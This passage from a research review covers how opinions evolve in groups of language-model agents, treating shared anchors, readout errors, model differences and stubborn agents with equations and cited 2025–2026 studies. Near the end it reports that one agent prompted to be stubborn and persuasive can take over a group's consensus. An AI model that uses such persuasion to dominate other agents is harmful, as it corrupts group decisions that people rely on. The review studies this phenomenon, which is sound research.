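An anchor can explain why agents might agree at the speed that averaging predicts but on a different value. Learners with the same anchor do agree, and copies of one model have the same training, so they plausibly share a built-in opinion b. If each agent gives b the weight 1 − a in every round and averages with the rest, then

x(t) − b = a^t W^t (x(0) − b),

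where subtracting b means subtracting it from every agent's value. Suppose a = 0.97 and the second-largest eigenvalue modulus of W is 0.8. After ten rounds, only 8% of the slowest pattern of disagreement is left, but the group has moved only about a quarter of the way to b. After 80 rounds it has covered 91% of the distance, and the starting opinions hardly matter. The disagreement halves every 2.7 rounds instead of the 3.1 that averaging alone would give, a difference that noisy scores could easily hide.

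In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether agents are pulled toward one opinion that is the same for all of them. Groups of 30 agents, all running Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3, discussed climate change, vaccines or gun control. Adding a term for this shared opinion to the fitted opinion models cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. The shared opinion had a weight of 0.17 to 0.37 per time step, and the neighbours' opinions had a weight of 0.004 to 0.17. Probine and colleagues note that the term may also include effects of the prompts and the scoring.

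Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) studied two-agent dialogues with six models in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*. They saw opinions move towards a point that depended on the topic, usually after the first exchange. Training a model further on opinionated messages moved this point towards the opinions in those messages.

The pull can also come from how agents write and read messages, because small misreadings in one direction add up over the rounds. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026), each agent's belief was a number that a program updated by a weighted average. A language model only put the belief into words, and another call to the model turned the words back into a number. Groups of 20 easily persuaded agents with a starting average of 0.50 agreed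 on 0.50 with gpt-5.4 and 0.44 with gpt-5.4-mini, but on 0.15 with claude-sonnet-4-6 and 0.01 with Llama-4-Scout.

Anchors limit how far such errors can accumulate. Liu and colleagues measure how far each stated belief falls from the anchored average that their model predicts. If every stated belief is within e of that average in each round, and every agent gives the group a weight of at most a, the stated beliefs stay within e/(1 − a) of the model's over any number of rounds. With e = 0.05 and a = 0.5, the bound is 0.1. Without anchors, the gap can grow in every round.

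### What explains the difference

The studies differ in several respects at once, so they cannot settle how much each one matters, but some comparisons are informative.

The task probably matters most. The agents of He and colleagues had no prior opinion about a fictional Noah, so they had little to pull them away from the average. Dhayalkar's agents judged facts and myths about which they already had opinions from training. The topics that Yazici and colleagues used fall between these two cases.

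The scale and the fitting method also matter. A sentiment score for a short message is coarse and may miss a shift of a few points in probability, while Dhayalkar's measurement of token probabilities detects even small escapes.

Prompts can make agents average. He et al. asked agents to combine views, and Yazici et al. gave them numerical weights. The final disagreement doubled without those weights. Dhayalkar's prompt only reported what another participant had said.

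The models also differ within the same experiment. The error for Mistral Large is more than 100 times that for DeepSeek V3. Size alone does not explain this, since Dhayalkar found fewer escapes from the range with Qwen2.5 at 3 billion parameters than at 7 billion, and larger models can escape too. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had three agents on a ring diagnose diseases from symptoms. The probability the agents gave the correct disease went more than 0.10 beyond the range of the starting values in 77% of runs with Llama-3.1-70B, 23% with Qwen3-32B and 27% with gpt-oss-20b. A mathematical model with a hidden anchor for each agent predicted unseen runs much better than averaging did for Llama, but not for the other two.

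Newer models give some evidence for averaging. In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) had five agents discuss multiple-choice questions, using GPT-5.4 Mini and two sizes of Qwen2.5. An averaging model anchored to each agent's starting belief, whose predictions always stay within the range of the starting beliefs, fitted the discussions with a mean squared error of 0.002. However, the weights had to change from question to question, and the many answer options that no agent considers likely make a low error easier to achieve.

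Leaving the range can be correct. If two agents start from even odds and each rightly gives a claim a probability of 0.8 based on independent evidence, the combined evidence supports 0.94. Averaging would keep both at 0.8. But copies of one model rarely have independent evidence. In the diagnosis experiment, Llama left the range most often and was right least often (43% of runs, against 57% for the other two models). Agents may also weigh evidence badly. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) compares a model's changes in confidence with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. The changes were 2.58 times too large after opposing advice and about right after supporting advice.

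### Stubborn agents

A single stubborn learner can determine a group's final value, but language-model agents are rarely stubborn about an opinion assigned by a prompt. In the fits of Probine and colleagues, the weight on the starting opinion never exceeded 0.04. The agents instead return to the opinion their model already holds.

This may be why stubborn agents had little success in shifting the average in Dhayalkar's simulations. In some runs, a tenth of the population gave the claim a probability of 0.95 throughout, whether it was true or false. With equal-weight averaging on a complete graph, they would have raised the others from an average of 0.5 to 0.85 within 30 rounds. In the simulations, the final average moved by at most 0.15. The stubborn agents' main effect was to prevent agreement. The share of runs that reached it fell from 100% to 0% with the Llama rule and from 100% to 83.3%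 with the Gemma 3 rule.

Stubborn agents have more influence when they can argue than when they can only repeat a number, like the simulated agents in Dhayalkar's populations. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) found that a single agent instructed to be stubborn and persuasive can take over a group. In Bause and colleagues' experiments, the agents that held most firmly to their first answer also had the most influence on the result, and the groups still reached consensus. Those agents tended to be confident, whether or not they were right.
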